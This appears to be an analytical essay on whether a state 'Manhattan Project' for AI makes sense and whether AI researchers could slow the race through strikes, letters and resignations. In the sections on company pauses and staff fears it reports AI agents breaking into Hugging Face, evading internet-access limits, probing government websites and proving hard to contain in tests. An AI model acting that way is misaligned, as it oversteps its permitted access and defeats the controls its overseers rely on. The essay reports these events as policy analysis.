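In 1943, most of the people designing an atomic bomb for the United States worked in one laboratory. The country's leading AI researchers now work for competing companies, which also control most of the country's AI chips. A government project that combined them would have more researchers and chips than any company has now. Supporters of such a project usually point to the Manhattan Project, but the war helped that project in ways a peacetime government could not easily reproduce.

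### How Groves and Oppenheimer filled Los Alamos

In November 1942, Groves and Oppenheimer picked a boys' school on a remote plateau in New Mexico as the site. The physicists working on bomb design were then at several universities, and Oppenheimer thought they would work faster if they could talk to each other every day. He travelled around the country recruiting them in person, often from other war work such as radar. Secrecy limited what he could say about the job. He recalled in 1954 that the prospect of vanishing into the desert for an unknown time, under partly military control, had bothered many of them. But they knew that a bomb might decide the war, and many feared that Germany would get one first.

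Groves at first planned to make the scientists army officers. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists whose help Oppenheimer badly wanted, objected that military discipline would harm the research. The laboratory stayed civilian, and the University of California ran it. The scientists lived behind a fence with their families, and censors read their letters.

Groves wanted people in the project to know only what they needed for their own jobs, and most workers at Oak Ridge had no idea they were enriching uranium. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer got him to accept open discussion among the scientists, including a regular meeting where they heard about each other's problems. That openness made it easier to move much of the staff to implosion in 1944, once it was clear that a plutonium bomb needed it. It also helped Fuchs, a Soviet spy, learn about much more of the bomb than his own work covered.

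The war helped the Manhattan Project most with recruitment. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, write that it let the government conscript almost everyone with the relevant talents. Oppenheimer had to persuade the senior scientists, so "conscript" is too strong for them, but he could hardly have persuaded so many in peacetime. When the war ended, many soon went back to their universities. Isolation and secrecy depended less on the war, since Los Alamos and Livermore kept both for decades afterwards. A government could build an isolated, secret laboratory for AI in peacetime, but the best researchers might not want to work there.

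### Three versions of an AI Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the US government would take charge of AGI. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site sometime between late 2026 and 2028, while a trillion-dollar cluster of chips went up at record speed. He presented this mainly as a forecast, whether or not people wanted it to happen.

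*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, argues that the government started the Manhattan Project once most scientists believed a bomb was feasible, and that it will react the same way to a growing consensus about AGI. The history fits this only loosely. The American programme sped up after the MAUD report, which rested on a calculation of the bomb's critical mass that very few people had thought to make. One convincing result might therefore move a government long before there is a consensus. But it is hard to think of a calculation that could show AGI is feasible as clearly as that one did for the bomb.

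In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability" (quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). The commission suggested multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so its version of the Manhattan Project would have left much of the work to private firms.

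On a visit to Oak Ridge in February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons notes. He was describing a race he thought had already begun, not proposing that the government run it.

### What the Genesis Mission pays for

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order that came closer to an official AI Manhattan Project, at least in its language. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directed the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines the government's scientific data with AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*, the platform is meant to train models on those data and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The Department of Energy (2025) said the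 goal was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Scientific American noted that the order did not set a budget.

The department chose its first 278 projects in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* (2026). *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports more than 5,000 applications. It highlights Prometheus, a $60 million project to use AI to design, build and run a nuclear reactor. The project aims to at least double the speed of the work and cut operating costs by more than half.

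In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger projects to its Genesis Mission (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). None of them is an attempt to build AGI. One team will simulate a fusion device, another will greatly enlarge a database of RNA structures, and a third will design microchips that can survive in space. "Super Intelligence" in the announcement means AI, because Trump had told the executive branch the week before to use the new term.

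The sums that people quote for Genesis cover very different things:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Over $5 billion | Commitments by about 15 federal agencies |
| $2.5 billion | Commitments by companies, partly in computing and access to models |
| $434 million | The Energy Department's spending in the first year |
| $159 million | The 12 projects of October 2026, over three years |
| $1.2 billion | The White House's 2027 request for the department's AI and quantum office, which both chambers of Congress rejected |
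| About $468 million | The ceiling for 2027 in a Senate draft |

The first-year figure comes from UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*, and most of the others come from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Each of the 12 new projects will get an average of about $4.4 million a year. The four biggest technology companies plan to invest as much in about five hours as the Department of Energy spent on the Genesis Mission in a year. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that a lack of funding was limiting its impact.

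Genesis could still be a good use of money. But it applies AI to science, while the commission wanted a programme to build AGI. It also depends on companies for some of its computing and models, whereas the Manhattan Project owned the plants that made its uranium and plutonium.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, have an internal team check that the controls work, and accept outside audits. Trump called this "self-policing". The companies kept their researchers,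 chips and power to decide what to build.

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the other leaders as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel director. They had 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. The force will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

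Clayton has talked about the job mostly as a regulator would. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and makes incident reporting a central priority. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force's concerns include misuse of AI by foreign states.

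These bodies could be the start of something larger, since Clayton also said that "the risk of not being first is high". So far, though, the government is coordinating its own agencies and asking companies to behave well, whereas Groves had a budget, construction crews and a weapon to deliver.

### When is a goal one large project away?

Whether a bigger project would work depends partly on the state of the science. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call a field "on the runway" when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and a huge increase in funding could finish the job within a few years. They use "surface area" to mean how easily people can divide a problem into parts and work on them all at once. When a problem has little surface area, progress depends on a few people having the next idea, and hiring thousands more barely helps.

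They argue, for example, that even if the US government had spent 40% of GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942, scientists could list the main tasks.

Levin and Maas suggest six signs that a field has reached the runway. They did not apply them to 1939 or to AI in 2026, but the history and the evidence about AI companies allow a rough attempt:

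| Sign | Fission, early 1939 | Fission, late 1942 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the remaining problems | No | Mostly | For better models, yes; for AGI, disputed |
| Known returns on extra resources | No; critical mass unknown | Roughly | Fairly good for test scores, poor for AGI |
| Money counts for more than new ideas | No | Yes, for making bomb material | Partly; chips are the largest cost, but methods still matter |
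| Several approaches to try at once | Few | Yes; several ways to separate uranium, plus plutonium | Yes, though most companies use similar methods |
| Quick results from experiments | Yes, in the laboratory | Slow for the big plants | Quick for small models, slow for the largest |
| Insiders act as if success is near | No | Yes | Companies do; governments mostly don't |

A field can be badly underfunded even when it is too immature for a crash programme. In early 1939 a Manhattan Project would have been premature, because nobody had calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb needed or proposed plutonium as an alternative. But physicists could have used more than the $6,000 that the uranium committee gave them, and more money for graphite and measurements might have let the large project start sooner.

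The Manhattan Project's list of problems was not complete in 1942 either. Los Alamos still had to measure many of the numbers it needed, and its scientists learned only in 1944 that a gun-type design would not work for plutonium. Martin and Halina's claim that the hard scientific work was over before the project began is therefore too strong. The project survived because it had people who could solve the new problem and a uranium bomb to fall back on. A field can therefore be ready for a project like this with some discoveries still to make, as long as no single one of them can stop the project.

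Whether one government project would work depends on its goal. Companies already know how to turn more chips and research into better models, and they are doing it about as fast as they can. It is much less clear that the same methods will lead to AGI. Levin and Maas took this possibility seriously in 2020 but thought it more likely that basic discoveries were still missing. They also allowed that AGI may never need a large project, if the last step turns out to be a single idea that takes few resources and makes existing machines far more capable.

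Part of their evidence was that no AI company had even a few billion dollars a year, when rich technology companies would be investing far more if AGI were within reach. They put a project of Manhattan size at about $80 billion a year and thought that only a few governments could afford it. The four largest technology companies now plan to invest about nine times that in a single year. By the reasoning of 2020, this is evidence that AGI is closer to being within reach. It isn't conclusive, because much of the money goes to serving existing customers and investors can be wrong. Governments can also invest too early. An American military programme spent about $100 million a year on intelligent machines between 1983 and 1993, long before anyone knew how to build them.

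The same figures weaken the case for a state project, since companies can now raise the kind of money that once only a government could. What a government could still do is combine them. Suppose that a project pools the chips of several equal companies and so has $m$ times as many as each had alone. If a company's own stock grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the pool gives the project what the company would have had after

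$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

years. With five companies and the recent growth rate of the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, that is 1.3 years, or 16 months. This is a one-time gain, and it assumes that the companies stop using the chips to serve their customers. The country would also lose five separate attempts at the problem, which matters more if nobody is sure which approach will work.

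### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

Everyone who saw the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, knew that the bomb worked. Martin and Halina object that AI has no equivalent test, because researchers don't agree on what would count as AGI. The managers of an AI project could argue for years about whether it had finished.

A government could choose a narrower goal, such as an AI that finds weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. Martin and Halina accept that narrow goals can be clear. But such a project would be an ordinary weapons programme that uses AI, and it would not need most of the country's researchers.

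They think AI has more in common with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments later regulated. Governments mostly buy the electricity, steel and jet engines their armies need from industry, and keep only the last stages secret, when these ordinary products are made into a bomber. With the atomic bomb, the secret and dangerous part began much earlier, because whoever had enough enriched uranium had already done most of the work of building one.

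How well the Manhattan Project analogy fits depends on how much work it takes to turn a trained model into a weapon. If an army has to add secret data and software to make a model useful, it can buy the model like any other supply. If the model can break into well-defended networks as soon as its training ends, the model itself needs guarding. OpenAI's limits on work with Astra suggest that hacking ability is moving AI towards the second case. For most other military uses, the comparison with electricity still seems better.

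### Companies already have the people and machines

When Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, no company owned a uranium separation plant, so he could build the industry without taking it from anyone. An AI project would have to hire researchers away from their employers and either rent the companies' data centres or take them over. Martin and Halina doubt that a modern government has the authority to gather experts in a remote laboratory under strict secrecy, and many could refuse.

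The best reply is that the project would not need a new Los Alamos. Levin and Maas say it could secretly support private companies and spread the work across many sites, since computing doesn't require everyone to be in one place. The Manhattan Project also used contractors. DuPont built Hanford, while the government paid for it and decided what to do with the plutonium.

DuPont had no commercial customers for the plutonium it made for the Manhattan Project, so it lost little business by keeping the work secret. AI companies earn their money by selling access to their models. A government that kept the best models secret would have to replace that income. If it let the companies keep selling access, rivals could learn from the models' answers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports more government involvement but warns that such a project "wouldn't be easy" to set up and secure.

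### Would it provoke rivals?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would invite sabotage. Its rivals would fear that it might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to them. They might hack the project to spoil a training run, or even bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

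Levin and Maas expect trouble even among governments that don't want to dominate anyone. A government that believes it could sprint to AGI will realise that others could too, and may start early for fear of being second. Other governments would see an official American project as strong evidence that the sprint had begun.

Rivals might threaten sabotage without carrying it out. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but it did not attack, and China tested its bomb in 1964. Rivals could also attack today's company projects, several of which the paper describes as AI Manhattan Projects. A state project would differ mainly by making the government's intentions plain and giving attackers fewer, more valuable targets. If pooling chips saves 16 months and a successful attack causes a two-year delay (an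 invented figure), pooling loses time on average once it makes such an attack more than two-thirds likely.

### Does the name mislead?

Gibbons says that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and wants the US government to have space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A Manhattan Project is a way of getting something sooner, so an official who thinks in those terms will probably ask how to speed up AI development before asking whether to.

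The historian Adam Tooze objects more to the way the name obscures the commercial interests behind AI. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, a 2026 Financial Times column in Arabic translation, he argues that the name makes AI sound urgent and reassuringly serious, as if sober scientists were serving a just cause. The Manhattan Project was a model of state industrial policy, while AI grew out of search engines and advertising, funded first by the technology companies' own cash and increasingly by Wall Street. The people in charge are businessmen with large conflicts of interest, so when they warn of disaster and ask for regulation, others suspect them of protecting their market.

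This describes AI now convincingly, but it doesn't show that a state project would fail, and someone could read it as a reason to have one. But public money would not remove the profit motive. Tooze also cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, much of it with private contractors who did their best to keep Washington alarmed.

### The case for security and public control

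The strongest practical argument for a state project is that it could better prevent theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined foreign state without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab. Government control would not guarantee secrecy, since Fuchs and Hall spied at Los Alamos. But a spy agency knows more about foreign hackers than a company does, and can vet staff more thoroughly.

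The other attraction of a government project is public control. Gibbons worries that a few chief executives can decide to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. In a government project, elected officials would make those decisions. But her nuclear comparison also shows the limits of public control, because the US president alone can order a nuclear attack, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with that. Moving AI from five chief executives to one president could concentrate power further unless Congress and the courts had a real say.

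A single project might also be safer because the teams within it would not be racing each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when $\mu = 1$ and no team's capability is known, merging four of five teams at maximum enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. But rival companies probably hate losing to each other less than rival governments do, and five companies with an enmity of 0.4 already have a 50% chance of disaster. If merging four of them turned the commercial rivalry into a national one at maximum enmity, the chance of disaster would still be 50%.

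RAND's finding supports government help with security, but agencies could vet employees, test defences and share intelligence about hackers without merging the companies. This would cost far less than a state project and look less threatening to other countries, though the American companies would still be racing each other.

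## Can scientists slow a race that needs them?

The researchers at those companies might be able to slow the race themselves. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that they have unusually strong bargaining power. Most employers can replace strikers, but so few people can do frontier research that an AI company would rather negotiate than lose a dozen of its best researchers.

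For a strike to work, researchers have to act together, since a company can usually cope with losing one person at a time. There must also be few people who could replace them, and the employer must be in too much of a hurry to wait for the strike to collapse or for newcomers to learn the job. Researchers in this position don't have to give up the work for good, as they would have under the pact Heisenberg described. They can ask for something smaller, such as a safety test or a delay.

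A race makes employers impatient, which helps the staff, but it also makes a delay costly to grant. Suppose that researchers at one company demand a pause of $c$ months, and that replacing them would set the company back $m$ months. Pausing puts the company $c$ months behind its rivals, while refusing puts it $m$ months behind. If it cares only about its place in the race, it agrees only when

$$m > c$$

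If replacing the staff takes four months, they can win a three-month pause but not a six-month one.

Researchers at rival companies can do better by making their pauses depend on each other. In the blog post's example, OpenAI orders its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a design that is harder to monitor, because Anthropic might otherwise build one first. OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike to prevent that. If both groups agree, a company that breaks the deal loses four months replacing its strikers while its rival goes straight back to work. A company that keeps the deal loses none of its lead over that rival, however long the pause lasts. The post concedes that Meta or another company outside the deal could still build the model.

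American law protects employees who act together over working conditions, even if there are only two of them and they have no union. It does not protect a strike over AI safety in general, and a deal between the staff of two companies might be borderline legal. Astral Codex Ten argues that firing dozens of people worth tens of millions of dollars each would hurt a company too much, even if the law allowed it.

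### What the bomb's scientists tried

Scientists had the most power over the bomb before any government knew that one was feasible. People often asked Frisch why he and Peierls hadn't kept their calculation to themselves. Ord quotes his answer that Britain was at war and the idea was "reasonably obvious", so some German scientists had very probably had it too. Frisch and Peierls therefore used their power to start a bomb programme.

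American scientists soon lost any formal say in nuclear policy. When Vannevar Bush took the MAUD report to Roosevelt, he mentioned that British scientists also advised their government on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want that in the United States, so he gave nuclear policy to a committee of senior officials, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Bush's diaries show that he did this partly to silence Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Ord considers this a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about atomic policy came from scientists, while politicians spent little time on it. The government could have asked for written advice without promising to follow it.

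Niels Bohr was famous enough to appeal directly to Roosevelt and Churchill. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that Stalin would help control it rather than race to build his own. According to Ord, Bohr convinced Roosevelt in 1944, and Roosevelt sent him to persuade Churchill, who rejected the idea out of hand. That September Roosevelt sided with Churchill and agreed to keep the project secret. Ord thinks the plan would have risked little, since Soviet spies already had the technology, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have cooperated. Bohr had to rely on his reputation because he could not have stopped the bomb by withholding his work.

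Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos near the end of 1944, when it was clear that Germany had no bomb. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* calls him the only scientist to resign from the project on ethical grounds. One physicist among thousands could hardly have slowed the project, and wartime secrecy kept him from explaining his decision publicly.

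In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack would make other countries lose trust in the United States and would set off an arms race. That same month, the officials in charge of the bomb's use asked four senior scientists to look for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender. Lawrence, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Compton considered many suggestions and reluctantly concluded that none would work, so the government received conflicting advice from its scientists.

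On 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him to take the danger of an arms race into account and not to use the bomb until Japan had been able to consider the full terms of surrender. Truman never saw it. In Ord's view, its main effect was to encourage Groves to act against Szilard and fire many of the signatories. The signatories made up about 1% of an informally estimated 6,000 to 10,000 scientists, and they did not threaten to strike.

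### Why they asked too late

The delay that scientists could cause by striking shrank as the bomb project advanced. In early 1940 two people could have withheld the idea of a small uranium bomb, at least until someone else thought of it. In 1944 a few specialists could have delayed work on implosion. By the time of the petition, the plutonium bomb had worked, the designers trusted the simpler uranium bomb, and the remaining bottleneck was producing fissile material. According to Ord, the next plutonium bomb was due within about ten days after Japan's surrender, and another ten days after that. A walkout at Los Alamos might have disrupted bomb assembly, but the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford would have kept running.

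The scientists' reasons for slowing down grew stronger over the same period. Most had wanted the project to go as fast as possible while Germany might be ahead. Germany's defeat gave them a reason to hesitate, but by then they had much less bargaining power.

The government had also spent about two billion dollars by then. James Byrnes, soon to become Secretary of State, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Ord rightly calls this a terrible reason to drop the bomb, but it shows how finishing a project can create pressure to use the result.

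Scientists gained more influence after the war, when they could speak in public and return to their universities. Many of them lobbied against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge. Others founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which still warns the public about nuclear war and other dangers. But the scientists did not stop the arms race. Ord concludes that, across all their efforts, they showed foresight and had some notable successes, but did not obviously make things better overall.

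### Protests over military AI

Some of the best-known protests by AI staff have been about military work. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* traces them to a 2018 petition by Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage.

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that OpenAI and Google were said to be negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist the same pressure.

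In February Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on electrical grids, helped organise a demonstration against military AI. When Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April, she responded by using sick leave and holidays to stop working, and she resigned in October. She said afterwards that petitions had not been enough and that "we should have gone on strike this year."

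This looks like a failure for the staff, although the letter may have affected the terms of the contract in ways the public can't see. It also shows the problem with any refusal by a single company, since its competitors can offer to do the work.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of progress.

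An open letter asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatories at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By the next day it had 1,224, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Thezvi stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one. News reports often missed this difference, including CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

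OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request, while Meta declined to comment. The two companies' support was easy to get because many of their leaders had signed. The signatories included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. The request therefore came partly from people running AI development, unlike Szilard's petition, whose signatories had little power over the Manhattan Project.

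The signatories had different reasons for signing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, valued the statement mainly for creating "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge could matter a great deal. In 1939 the French physicists published partly because they expected others to, and a public list of names makes it easier for researchers to know what colleagues at rival companies think.

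But the signatories did not threaten to stop working if the government refused. Their statement therefore shows that AI staff can organise across companies, one of the conditions for bargaining, but doesn't show what they could win.

### What made the companies pause?

The companies took several steps towards caution that summer and autumn, and it is tempting to credit their staff with all of them. The timing suggests a more mixed picture:

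| 2026 | What the company did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI paused some of its training | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* | More than 1,100 employees, including executives, had signed it |
| September | Amodei called for slower progress | Staff had given public warnings, and Anthropic had reported break-ins by its own models |
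| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | An agent had got round limits on its internet access |

Security incidents explain the training pauses best. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to the agent that evaded its internet restrictions, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. On either account, OpenAI was reacting to what its models had done. Employees may have argued for the pauses in private, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI would have kept training without their pressure.

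The case that staff had influence is stronger for Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Earlier in September Jacob Coxon, a mathematician who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic over the race to superintelligence. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, reports that the essay also came after Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly warned that AI might wipe out humanity within a decade. But Amodei had already signed the July statement, and the break-ins gave him another reason to write. The order of events can't show which of these mattered most.

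The essay also asked for less than its title might suggest. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that companies must slow the improvement of their models, but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic and OpenAI continued to train more powerful systems.

By November, employees of the AI companies were having the argument too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some employees thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could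 slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how widely their colleagues shared these views.

Two days earlier Pachocki had proposed industry-wide limits, under which companies would go further only if they understood how their models behaved. Altman supported him. Staff at several companies could help enforce such a deal, since they would probably notice a breach before anyone else.

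### Leaving, and being made to leave

Resignations had continued all year. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic in February. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left and argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants.

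Resignations seldom take much work away from the race, though they draw attention, and these researchers could give their reasons in public, as Rotblat could not. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had lost out to impressive products, and then joined Anthropic to continue his safety research. Coxon's resignation is the clearest protest because he gave up unvested company shares. According to HuffPost's *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, he objected to the direction of the whole race and had not seen Anthropic sacrifice safety for speed in any particular decision. Anthropic therefore could not have kept him by changing one policy.

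Staff who stay and object can lose their jobs. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes the company saying they had "mishandled sensitive information". Astral Codex Ten says the accusations now seem to be false, but the public evidence does not settle the matter. The researchers warned that their dismissal could discourage others from raising concerns, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Groves's treatment of Szilard's co-signers probably had a similar effect, though his scientists could not take their complaint to the newspapers.

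### Washington's answer

The July statement was a request to the American government, and the president has mostly rejected its premise. Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "HOAX" that would weaken the United States against China. The voluntary White House accord left the pace of development to the companies. The American–Chinese dialogue announced in September may be the closest thing yet to the international effort the signatories wanted, but the two governments have announced no tools for slowing development.

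Some members of Congress want much stricter measures than the signatories asked for. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions one proposal to ban superintelligence and another, from Senator Bernie Sanders, to sentence people who develop it to 20 years in prison. After the November report, Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear directly from the worried employees.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft of a federal law. As Wiblin describes it in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the draft would let the government halt the training of a model if the Commerce Secretary showed a court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it. The draft would also override many state laws. Such a weak power to halt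 training is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's support for tools to slow the whole industry, though Wiblin is a critic of the bill and a company can reasonably want protection from arbitrary orders.

### How AI staff differ from the bomb's scientists

AI researchers have more bargaining power than the physicists had in 1945. They can talk to journalists and to each other. Another company will hire them if theirs fires them, so they risk less by objecting. Their employers are in a close race and would suffer from even a short strike. Wiblin argues that companies already make concessions for fear that staff will decide they are the "bad guys" and leave. Researchers can therefore have influence without making a formal threat.

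The ease of changing jobs also weakens scientists' leverage, because a researcher who quits one company over safety may join a rival. The total amount of AI research hardly changes unless researchers leave the industry or staff at several companies refuse the same work.

AI scientists may also be reluctant to slow their companies down because they have so much money at stake. When Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, its founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion at the end of the first day, according to Common Dreams. That is roughly 29% of the company. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time in early trading on the day Mills published her report. One morning's trading proves little, but employees who warn the public about their own models are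 also putting their savings at risk.

Shares could help the staff in other ways. Someone who has already made a fortune from them can afford to resign, whereas Coxon had to give up money to do so. Employees who own a large part of a company could also try to influence it as shareholders, though their influence would depend on their shares' voting rights.

The greatest threat to AI researchers' bargaining power is the technology they are building. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by the company's own measure, and Astral Codex Ten warns that automation could start making AI researchers obsolete as early as 2027. They would then lose their leverage as the physicists did when the work passed from designers to factories, and probably just as more of them became frightened enough to use it. The company in the earlier example needed four months to replace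 its strikers. If it could replace them in a day by running more copies of a model, it would have no reason to pause, even if the staff of every company had made a deal.
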